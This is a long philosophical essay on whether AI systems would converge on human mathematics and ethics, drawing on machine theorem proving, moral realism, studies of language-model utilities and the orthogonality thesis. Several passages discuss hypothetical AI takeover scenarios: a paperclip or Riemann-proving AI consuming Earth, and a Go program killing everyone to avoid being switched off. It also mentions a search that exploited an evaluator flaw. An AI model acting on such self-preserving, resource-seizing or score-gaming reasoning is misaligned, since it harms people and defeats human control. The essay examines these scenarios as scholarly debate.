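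Language models may also have concepts that don't appear in their writing. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether such models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They argue that there are more possible distinctions than finite human descriptions. This doesn't establish that trained models use any of the indescribable ones, which they treat as a question for experiments. They also note that most methods for studying models start with a human concept and look for it inside the model, as the first chess study did. Such methods are good at finding concepts that people and models share, but are likely to miss concepts that only models have.

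### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would use a system that, like Minimo, can learn without human mathematics, but that can also define concepts and reuse theorems. Researchers could train several systems of this design on group theory. Some would start from the axioms alone, and others would first learn from mathlib. A third set would first learn from a version of mathlib without one important idea and everything that depends on it.

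The quotient group would be a good concept to remove from the training data. It is formed from a group by ignoring certain differences between the group's elements. For example, ignoring multiples of 12 in the whole numbers gives the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Much of group theory depends on this construction, and its general definition is long enough that a system would be unlikely to arrive at it by chance.

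The researchers would count a concept as rediscovered if Lean could prove the machine's definition equivalent to the human one, even if the machine reached it by an unusual route, as HR did with the powers of two. They would also need a program that combines definitions at random, to measure how often concepts of the same length turn up by chance. By that standard, refactorable numbers might be only weak evidence.

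If the systems that started from axioms regularly arrived at quotient groups, mathematics itself would explain most of the likeness. If only those trained on the complete library used them, human training data would be the better explanation, provided the other systems could prove theorems about equally well. If they couldn't, they might have been too weak to reach quotient groups.

AI systems might agree with one another but not with people. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two independently trained systems could converge on a distinction that humans cannot adequately describe. The evidence that AI models converge at all is disputed. According to one hypothesis, capable models tend towards a shared representation of reality. A later analysis that corrected for model size found much weaker evidence of overall convergence, although models still tended to agree about which items are closely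 related. Agreement among machines alone would suggest that the subject itself leads them to similar mathematics, but not necessarily to human mathematics.

Even this experiment would not remove every human influence. People arrived at the axioms of group theory after studying many examples, so a system that starts with those axioms inherits a human decision about what is worth studying. Some systems should therefore start with axioms that nobody has investigated and be free to change them, so that researchers can see whether the systems ever begin to study groups.

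The reward is harder to make neutral. Rewarding definitions that shorten later proofs would encourage the systems to build theories, which Minimo's training did not do, but people also value short proofs. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with other rewards, such as how many new theorems a definition makes provable or how quickly a computer can check the proofs. If quotient groups appeared only when the reward was for short proofs, then group theory would lead to them only for reasoners that, like mathematicians, favor short proofs.

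## From agreement in mathematics to agreement in ethics

Suppose systems that had never seen human mathematics did regularly arrive at quotient groups and other human concepts. Very different reasoners would then agree about a subject that none of them can see or touch. Someone who holds the convergence hope could argue that ethics works in the same way:

1. Able reasoners of any origin come to agree in mathematics, although they cannot perceive numbers or sets.
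2. There are moral truths, and able reasoners can learn them in a similar way, by reflection instead of observation.
3. Able reasoners of any origin would therefore come to agree in ethics.
4. People already know some of these truths, so the reasoners would agree on something continuous with human ethics.

The argument assumes moral realism. It also addresses only half of the hope for convergence, because a machine could know what is right and not act on it.

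This version is a reconstruction. The philosophers who came closest to it wrote before 2022 and did not use machine mathematics as evidence.

### Parfit's mountain and Petersen's paperclips

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, traces the comparison between mathematics and ethics back to Plato and quotes a later example from G. E. Moore. A man adds 5, 7 and 9 and gets 34, because he started with 5 + 7 = 25. Nobody would conclude from his answer that the sum has no correct value. Moore thought that moral disagreements also come from mistakes, which are harder to point out because ethics is more intricate.

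Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, hoped that ethics might one day reach the agreement that mathematics has. Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, quotes the end of Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, which describes ethics without religion as a very young subject. "We cannot yet predict whether, as in Mathematics, we will all reach agreement," Parfit wrote, but he did not think it irrational to have high hopes.

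In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that followers of three rival moral traditions agree more than they think, and are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, contractualists for principles that no one could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. According to Parfit, the best versions of the three theories select the same principles.

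Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, notes that members of all three traditions accused Parfit of misrepresenting their views. But he grants Parfit the agreement for the sake of argument and asks what it would prove. A consequentialist and a Kantian may both condemn a lying promise, one because of its results and the other because nobody could will that everyone make such promises. These explanations of why it is wrong compete, whereas two proofs of the same theorem can both be good.

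Rosen doubts that agreement shows much in any case. Almost everyone now believes slavery is wrong, but people in the ancient world agreed just as widely that it was justifiable. He regards the change as a huge moral improvement. The improvement can't consist in more people agreeing, since they agreed before.

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) argues that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of cognition, a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking. Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) tries to show how a machine might do so.

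Petersen starts with a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paperclips as possible, turns everything into paperclips, including people. He points out that "paperclip" is vague. Does a clip 20 nanometres long count? Does an ordinary one count if there is no paper left for it to hold? Designers could not answer every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to work out what its goal is. Petersen thinks it would look for the version of the goal that best fits its other aims and its beliefs.

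Petersen then extends this search for coherence to other agents. A machine that makes long-term plans has to cooperate with its later versions. Because software is easy to copy, a later version of the machine is not sharply distinct from a separate descendant. Petersen argues that the machine is connected in the same way to its designers, and through them to everyone else. He thinks a machine looking for coherence among all these agents' goals would in effect be reasoning ethically.

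Petersen gives this only about a 30% chance of being true of superintelligences in general, and he exempts machines whose goals are simple enough to program exactly. His argument seems weakest where it moves from a machine's descendants back to its designers. A machine that wants its descendants to share its goals has no matching reason to adopt its makers' goals. The makers' intentions are good evidence of what an unclear instruction meant, so the machine might make useful paperclips, but it would need some further reason to care about everybody's interests.

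### Checking a moral argument

Machine mathematics has advanced mainly where a program could decide whether an attempt had succeeded. AlphaTensor's patterns had to add up to the right array, FunSearch's results were scored by counting points, and AlphaProof's proofs had to pass Lean's kernel. When AlphaEvolve's evaluator had a flaw, the search exploited it. The First Proof organizers received nearly all their answers in prose and had no definitive score three months later.

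Ethics has no agreed equivalent of a kernel or a score. Developers could reward a model whenever human raters approve of its moral judgments, but a high score would then show that the model predicts the raters well, including their mistakes. Rosen raises a similar problem about people. Parfit held that we recognize moral truths by intuition, and Rosen asks how anyone could tell whose intuitions are clouded.

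Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, answers an older form of this objection, in which the philosopher James Rachels pointed out that mathematics has proofs and ethics does not. A mathematical proof shows that a theorem follows from certain axioms. One can also choose some moral claims as axioms and prove what follows from them. A program could even check the result. Take these three claims:

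- One should never lie.
- One should always save an innocent life if one can do so without harming anyone.
- Sometimes a harmless lie is the only way to save an innocent life.

Together the claims require somebody both to lie and not to lie. Unless people can be morally required to do the impossible, at least one claim is false. We could use Lean to confirm this, but not to decide which claim to give up.

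Mathematicians face the same kind of choice about their axioms. As Clarke-Doane points out, axioms are often less obvious than the theorems they imply. The Axiom of Replacement, a standard axiom of set theory, is roughly the claim that replacing each member of a set with something else, by a definite rule, produces another set. It implies that there are extremely large infinities, and few people would find it self-evident. But it also lets mathematicians prove things they do find plausible, such as that the ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in an ordering, continue past all the whole numbers and then past a second endless run.

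Clarke-Doane argues that people justify their basic beliefs in both mathematics and ethics by a method philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. In this method, one starts with particular judgments that seem right, looks for general principles that would account for them, and revises both until they fit together.

This is a good reply to Rachels because it shows that proof alone doesn't justify mathematics either. But it doesn't show that the success of machine provers extends to ethics. Those systems succeeded at deriving consequences, which a kernel can check. Their success didn't involve weighing axioms against intuitions, which a kernel can't check.

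The result of reflective equilibrium also depends on the judgments one starts with. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Such a person could make his principles and particular judgments agree as successfully as anyone else, and would end up with a consistent ethics that favors cruelty.

### Agreement about what follows

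People supplied the axioms for nearly all of the machine proofs in the record, and even Minimo started with human ones. Proofs in Lean commonly rest on three standard axioms. One is a form of the Axiom of Choice, which says that for any collection of nonempty sets, there is a way to choose one member from each. Some mathematicians reject this axiom, but when Lean accepts a proof that uses it, they can still agree that the conclusion follows from it.

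Most mathematicians never need to decide which axioms are true. Clarke-Doane writes that they are "overwhelmingly concerned with questions of logic", meaning what follows from various axioms, and that few have a serious view on which are true. Those who do have views disagree sharply. George Boolos thought one could reasonably doubt that every set has a set of all its subsets. Hermann Weyl rejected a principle that underlies standard calculus. Edward Nelson even rejected the claim that every natural number has a successor.

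There aren't many such dissenters, but Clarke-Doane argues for measuring them as a share of the people who have an opinion, not by their absolute number. He adds that mathematicians usually have no personal or religious stake in the answer. Their disagreements are therefore harder to blame on bias than moral disagreements are.

Clarke-Doane uses these points to defend moral realism against the charge that it is less credible than realism about mathematics. But they weaken the convergence argument by reducing its first premise to the claim that able reasoners agree about what follows from axioms they share. In ethics, the equivalent would be agreement only about what follows from shared moral principles. A consequentialist machine and a Kantian machine could agree on exactly what each theory implies for a given case and still act in opposite ways.

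Someone could reply that both subjects include basic claims that almost nobody disputes. Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who denies that 7 is prime or that burning babies for fun is wrong, apart from those who think that all of mathematics or all of ethics rests on an error. It would be reassuring if superhuman reasoners accepted even that much ethics. But he also points out that such simple claims are compatible with very unusual theories. Nelson could agree that 7 is prime and still reject a basic rule of arithmetic. Similarly, a machine could condemn cruelty for fun and still have alarming views about what may be done to people for a larger purpose.

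### Truths that cause nothing

Human success in mathematics is itself puzzling. People can see a tree because light from it reaches their eyes, but the number 2 doesn't cause anything. Paul Benacerraf asked how anyone could know about things that have no effects. Hartry Field turned this into a challenge for realists, arguing that if it seems impossible in principle to explain why our beliefs about numbers are reliable, we have less reason to hold them.

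Sharon Street raised a related problem for ethics. *Knowing What Matters* (Chappell, 2012) illustrates it with aliens who think that suffering is good in itself, a view that can be consistent. If moral facts cause nothing, then evolution and culture shaped human morality without their influence. It would be a striking coincidence if people had ended up with the one correct morality among all the consistent ones. Street compares someone who claims to have found it with someone who insists, with no independent evidence, that she has won the lottery.

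Parfit replied that nobody could show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the correct time. Chappell adds that the lottery comparison is misleading. We know that every ticket has the same chance because we know how the draw works, but no random draw decided which morality is true. A realist can therefore start from her belief that pain is bad and conclude that evolution, by favouring cooperation and sympathy, happened to lead people to roughly correct moral beliefs.

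This is a reasonable defence of human moral knowledge, but it implies that convergence is less likely. In Chappell's account, people can know moral truths because they have the right kind of psychology. The aliens lack that psychology, and more intelligence would only help them pursue suffering more effectively. A machine with an unfamiliar psychology might be in the same position.

Parfit would have found real aliens of this kind more worrying than imaginary ones. The blog post *on parfit on knowing what matters* (2018) quotes his claim that deep actual disagreement, even in ideal conditions, would challenge our moral beliefs much more than merely possible disagreement. If he was right, superhuman machines could weaken the case for moral realism by reasoning flawlessly and still disagreeing with people. The post asks what new evidence we could get from learning that a view has actual supporters.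 If it provides none, philosophers should already take account of every coherent view they can describe, whether or not anyone builds a machine that holds it.

For mathematics, Clarke-Doane has suggested another answer to Benacerraf's problem: mathematical facts may be so plentiful that knowing them is no mystery. On this view, called *pluralism*, every consistent set of axioms truly describes some structure, so mathematicians who reason consistently can hardly go wrong. Pluralism would explain how able reasoners succeed in mathematics without perceiving its objects. But it also removes the pressure to agree, since two reasoners with conflicting axioms can both be right.

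### Two geometries and one dose of medicine

In *Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane introduces pluralism with Euclid's parallel postulate. According to the postulate, if a line crosses two others and the inside angles on one side add up to less than 180°, those two lines will meet on that side.

For example, let A and B be one unit apart. One line leaves A at 90° to the segment AB, and another leaves B on the same side at 80°. The angles add up to 170°, so on a flat plane the lines meet, about 5.7 units from A. In the hyperbolic plane, which curves like a saddle at every point, the postulate is false. If A and B are one unit apart on that plane's natural scale, the lines meet only if the angle at B is less than about 40°, so at 80° they never meet.

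A pluralist sees no conflict here, because each geometry is true of its own kind of line. Physicists can ask which one fits the space we live in, but mathematicians can study both without having to choose.

A doctor has one dose of a medicine, which she has promised to a patient who will die without it. Five more patients arrive, each of whom needs a fifth of the dose to survive. Under one moral system, she should save as many lives as possible, and under another, she should keep a promise on which somebody's life depends.

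If pluralism is true of ethics too, each system correctly describes its own kind of obligation, which we can call outcome-duty and promise-duty. The doctor has an outcome-duty to divide the dose and a promise-duty not to. These facts are as compatible as the two geometries, and she may know both with certainty. But she has only one dose and still has to decide whether to divide it. She could ask which duty she ought to follow, but the answer depends on what she means by "ought". In the outcome sense she ought to follow her outcome-duty, and in the promise sense her promise-duty.

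Clarke-Doane concludes that the questions at the centre of our normative lives "are not settled by the facts -- even the normative facts". If he is right, two superhuman doctors could agree on every moral fact and treat the patients differently.

Parfit would have rejected the pluralist's starting point, because he held that conflicting moralities cannot all be true. Matti Eklund takes pluralism seriously but finds more problems in it than Clarke-Doane does. In *The Normative Pluriverse*, he criticizes Clarke-Doane's version of the challenge and develops a better one, aimed at an important form of realism about what people ought to do. He thinks pluralism has serious consequences but that identifying them requires care.

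Clarke-Doane's pluralism about mathematics has an exception for the whole numbers. His *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024) describes this position as a partial vindication of the idea that God created a unique set of whole numbers but many variations on other structures. Questions about primes, including the Riemann hypothesis, would then have a single correct answer. A defender of the convergence hope could say that ethics resembles arithmetic rather than geometry in this respect. The success of machine provers can't settle which comparison is right, because a prover can work equally well with Euclid's axioms and with hyperbolic ones.

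### What language models agree on

Language models already answer moral questions, so researchers can test whether more capable models give more similar answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that they do. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, presenting each pair in both orders.

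From the choices, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Their method gives an outcome x an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

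Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' lists of utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had more similar utilities, even when they came from different model families. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If the inheritance explanation is right here too, the agreement is weak evidence about reasoners with independent origins.

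Some of the trend may also come from noise. Weaker models were more likely to give inconsistent answers, for example by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained such a cycle. A model whose answers are partly random will not closely resemble any other model. Similarity would therefore rise as answers became more consistent, even if the underlying values stayed the same.

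People would also not welcome some of the values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it weighted one Japanese life about the same as ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Later work questions whether a single list of utilities adequately describes a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but the study also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the assumption that inconsistent choices are random noise around one ranking. Under that assumption, a model that chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time should choose A over C at least 90% of the time. The study found that models'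 choices violate this rule by more than chance would explain.

Both results can be right. A model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would break the rule, but the ranking A, B, C would still predict its usual choice for every pair. But if models switch between several rankings, two models could have similar utilities on average and still disagree in particular situations.

The evidence on whether larger models make moral judgments closer to people's is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance from human preferences was typically about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large (distance scaled as size to the power of −0.10). Size accounted for only half of the variation. The larger models also differed less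 from one another.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite for a different set of questions. Each major company's more advanced models were further from a human baseline, though the sample was small. Models from different companies also gave systematically different weight to values such as loyalty. The study suggests the companies' fine-tuning (further training to shape a model's answers) as a possible cause, but could not establish this. If ability alone drew models towards the moral truth, the company that built them should matter less.

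How models justify their answers also seems to depend more on training than on ability. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas on this scale. Every model averaged between stages 5 and 6, including one with only 8 billion parameters, and larger models scored only slightly higher. Small models are much worse than large ones at mathematics, so their similar scores in ethics more likely come from learning how people write when they appeal to principles than from reasoning.

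Baumann's distinction between verdicts and explanations also applies to models. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same verdict on ethical cases 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the human annotators. The models also largely agreed with the people, but relied on different moral grounds.

A fairer test would need systems that had never read human moral writing. But ethics, unlike the games AlphaZero played, has no rules that define a win, so researchers would have to choose what to reward, and their choice might determine the result. If they rewarded cooperation in groups, the system would probably learn to return favours and punish cheats. That would confirm that these habits help groups cooperate, but it wouldn't show that they are right.

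## Recognizing and acting on a superhuman ethics

Suppose the convergence argument succeeds, and there are moral truths that machines of many different origins have learned and agree about. One of the machines says that keeping pets is gravely wrong. Most people see nothing wrong with it, and reading the machine's reasons would take longer than a lifetime. People would need a way to tell whether the verdict is correct. They would also want to know whether a machine that knows right from wrong will do what is right.

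### Four questions about a verdict on pets

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof without reading it because it passed Buzzard's four tests: the formal statement was correct, the code compiled, the code proved that exact statement, and the proof did not exploit a kernel bug.

Buzzard illustrates the first test in a 2026 post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*. He gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who knows Lean can find the mistake by reading the line.

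A moral verdict can go wrong in the same way. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers how a machine whose only goal is to win at Go would judge the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To the machine, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so it would correctly reject the claim. If the term meant breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine could correctly accept the claim. People would therefore have to know what "wrong" means in the verdict on pets, and philosophers have no agreed definition of it like the one Mathlib has for the zeta function.

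In mathematics, a proof can support the definitions it uses. Axiom Math has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false. In ethics, a bad definition of "wrong" might never be exposed this way, since a valid argument could still use it to reach a verdict on pets.

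If the machine can write its moral reasons as a deduction from stated premises, a program could check each step, however long the argument, much as compiling checks a formal proof. Checking a long argument can take a powerful computer. When Buzzard ran out of memory compiling the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores. But much moral reasoning weighs one consideration against another, such as a dog's safety and company against its confinement. Logic doesn't determine how much each consideration counts, so the machine would have to state those weights as premises.

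Sutherland's check of the Riemann proof listed the axioms the proof uses. A program could list the premises of a moral deduction too, and this might help people more than any other part of the check. If there were only five, people could judge them without reading the argument. They might find all five more certain than their belief that keeping pets is acceptable, which would be a good reason to change their minds. They might instead decide that such a strange conclusion discredits one of the premises. A list of 10,000 premises, or a short list that used unfamiliar concepts, would help much less.

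People could ask for a readable summary instead, but it might not match the checked argument, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes proof. A machine's summary of its case against pets could give attractive reasons that appear nowhere in the checked argument.

Bugs are the hardest problem to carry over to ethics. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number n eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly replaces it with n/2 when it is even and 3n + 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of False, a statement that should never have a proof. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

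A proof of False is an unmistakable sign of a fault. A fault in a machine's moral training, such as a prejudice that all its human raters shared, might produce no such sign, because prejudiced principles can be consistent.

Mathematicians also guarded against bugs by running the Riemann proof through several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is a very different kind of program from the AI models whose proofs it checks. People could ask several AI systems about pets, but systems that learned from the same human writing may make the same mistakes.

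### Taking a machine's word for it

People who can't check a verdict might still accept it on the machine's authority. Mathematicians do something similar. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

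Philosophers disagree about whether believing something on another person's word, which they call relying on *testimony*, is worse in ethics than elsewhere. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses an example from a 2009 paper by Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys meat but realizes that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills thinks that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so for themselves.

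One explanation is that Eleanor lacks understanding of what she knows. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) compares this to knowing a physics formula without understanding why it has one constant rather than another. For Hills, moral understanding consists of abilities, such as giving and following moral explanations. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her view that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't merely have access to one. A machine that gave reliable moral verdicts would give everyone that access.

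Sarah McGrath saw moral deference as a problem for moral realism. If some moral facts are deep and hard to find, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to experts on geography. If it does seem stranger, realists need to explain why. So do people who hope for convergence, because they expect machines to be the experts.

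Sliwa imagines Sam, who sees a drowning child, can't decide whether to ruin his expensive suit to save the child, and phones a friend to ask. She attributes our unease about such cases to the person's moral ignorance, to controversy over the question or to ulterior motives, rather than to testimony itself. Everyday requests for moral advice seem sensible, as when a couple planning a wedding asks a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents. The friend has no stake in the answer and may be better at recognizing unfairness, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

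The comparison with X-rays works best when the adviser applies a principle the person being advised already accepts. Most people agree it is wrong to make animals suffer for our amusement. If the machine had noticed that pets suffer in ways their owners miss, accepting its verdict would be much like accepting a diagnosis, and vets could look for the suffering. Accepting a completely new principle seems harder to justify, although Sliwa doubts that we can sharply separate learning a principle from learning to apply it.

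Trusting advisers also requires evidence that they are reliable. Doctors can check an X-ray reading against what a surgeon later finds. People could check a machine's moral verdicts against their own only on questions they could already answer, and a machine that did well on those might still be wrong about pets.

Understanding why a claim is true also has a practical use in ethics that it often lacks in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis has a precise statement, so a mathematician who can't follow a proof of it would still know what she may conclude from the result. Someone who accepts an AI's verdict that keeping pets is wrong, but doesn't know why, can't tell whether to give up the dog she already has or whether the verdict covers guide dogs. She could ask the AI about each case, but it would then be making many of her decisions.

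This doesn't mean Eleanor should ignore a source she has good reason to trust. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but denies that people would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony. If Eleanor ignored her friend and never thought about meat again, she would have neither knowledge nor understanding. Accepting a moral claim on authority is therefore worse than accepting a theorem that way mainly because the authority is harder to check and the bare claim is less useful.

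### Learning the reasons later

An optimist can reply that people need to take the machine's word only for a while. Later they could work through its reasons themselves, or the machine could teach them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of mainly deferential. A machine could explain its argument against pets in stages, answer objections and suggest cases for people to judge themselves.

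Evidence from mathematics and chess gives this reply some support. Specialists turned GPT-5.4 Pro's poorly written proof for Erdős problem 1196 into a short argument and used it on other problems. They also simplified the unit distance proof, and chess grandmasters learned from positions chosen to illustrate AlphaZero's concepts. But understanding is not always quick. People took decades to explain Strassen's seven products, and after half a century they still have no proof of the four colour theorem that a person can check by hand. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years.

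A delay in understanding usually does little harm in mathematics, because people can use a theorem while they work on its proof. But if keeping pets is gravely wrong, people would have to decide whether to stop before they understood why it was wrong.

The ideas that people have understood so far may also be the easier kind. Pierucci and colleagues contrast ideas that people were unlikely to think of, but can understand once they see them, with distinctions that no human concept adequately captures. The proof for problem 1196 contained an idea of the first kind. The mathematical successes don't show that people could learn a moral distinction of the second kind.

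In mathematics, people can also check whether they have digested a proof correctly. When Anthropic's researchers had Claude shorten the Riemann proof, Lean confirmed that the new versions proved the same theorems. If a machine shortened its moral argument to ten pages, no proof checker could confirm that its premises were still worth believing. A good teacher who held a false view might also leave people feeling they understood why it was true. People should therefore be more cautious about a moral explanation that persuades them than about a simplified proof that passes Lean.

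### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentioned the example after Alpöge's announcement. Such an AI might know that destroying the Earth is wrong, but whether that knowledge would stop it depends on how moral judgment relates to motivation.

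David Hume thought beliefs alone never motivate anyone to act. On his view, the belief that lying is wrong affects what someone does only if they also have a relevant desire, such as a desire to avoid doing wrong. Internalists disagree, because they think sincerely judging an act to be wrong brings some motivation not to do it. They can accept that people sometimes do what they believe is wrong, since a stronger desire can outweigh that motivation. Externalists, including Hume on this reading, think someone could make the same judgment and have no motivation to act on it.

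Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis fits well with Hume's view but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could still be true:

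- The agent could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs.
- An agent could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs.
- A machine could pursue a goal effectively without having anything like human beliefs and desires.

The thesis is also compatible with objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. Bostrom allows that such facts may exist, but a machine could plan brilliantly and still lack the faculty needed to comprehend them. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, so he need not be unintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

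Those who hope for convergence assume that capable machines will learn the moral truth, so they reject Bostrom's second possibility. They must still account for overriding desires and for minds very unlike ours. *The domain of orthogonality* objects that self-motivating moral truths would rule out many of the goals Bostrom allows. This would follow if moral motivation always prevailed, but if it is only one influence among several, a machine could have some motivation to spare the Earth and still take it apart.

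Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from this claim to a stronger one that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. People don't choose an AI's goals at random, and a machine trained to treat others well might do so. But its good behaviour would then come from training, so it would not show that moral knowledge motivates by itself.

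### Müller and Cannon's challenge

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, question the use of the orthogonality thesis in a well-known argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the thesis itself, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. An AI beyond human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, but the thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

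Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program. People who warn about AI say the program could realize that it can't win if it is switched off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon argue that a program able to think beyond the board in this way should also be able to realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They accept that a machine might see that its goals are wrong and still lack the motivation to change them, but they say this is an extra assumption that needs its own defence.

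Häggström replies that a machine can reflect on its goal without giving it up. Suppose a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips. Changing goals would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its present one. It might change if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, but it would still be changing in order to get more paperclips.

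This reply is strong for a machine with one clear goal, but weaker for a machine with several vague or conflicting goals, because it could use some of them to criticize the others. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A machine with such goals might change them considerably, but it could end up with a more consistent version of them rather than the moral truth.

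Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips. That assumption would fail under what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", which has three parts:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows it must act on it.

If each part independently had an even chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. The convergence argument assumes the first two, but its defenders still need the third to be true. Häggström doubts that all three are true but thinks people should give the combination some probability.

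He also mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that reflection might lead machines to one of several stable sets of goals, depending on the goals they start with. People would then have some choice over a machine's final goals, but less than if it could keep any goal.

Even if a machine found the correct ethics and acted on it, people might not like the result. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what would happen if the true morality were to maximize pleasure. A machine that acted on it might convert all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine gets almost everything else. People would therefore have a strong interest in checking the machine's ethics before it acted, which again requires them to recognize a correct verdict.

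### Why theorem proving reveals little about motives

A machine that proves a theorem has learned that something is true, which could be evidence about whether machines can learn moral truths, if moral knowledge is enough like mathematical knowledge. It is hardly any evidence about whether they would act on those truths. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, wouldn't oblige a machine to do anything, so we couldn't observe whether it acted on what it had learned.

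Lean also makes it largely irrelevant whether a program is built to seek the truth or only to get its proofs accepted. AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. As long as the kernel works, either kind of program has to produce a valid proof to have it accepted. Both kinds would leave the same record of proved theorems, so a reader can't tell from the record which kind produced it.

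Researchers could learn more from cases where doing what a system judges right means giving up something it was trained to obtain. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between language models' stated preferences and their behaviour, so asking a model what it would do is not enough. Even a system that always made the sacrifice might have learned to do so from its training. Ruling this out would require testing a system that nobody had trained to behave well.
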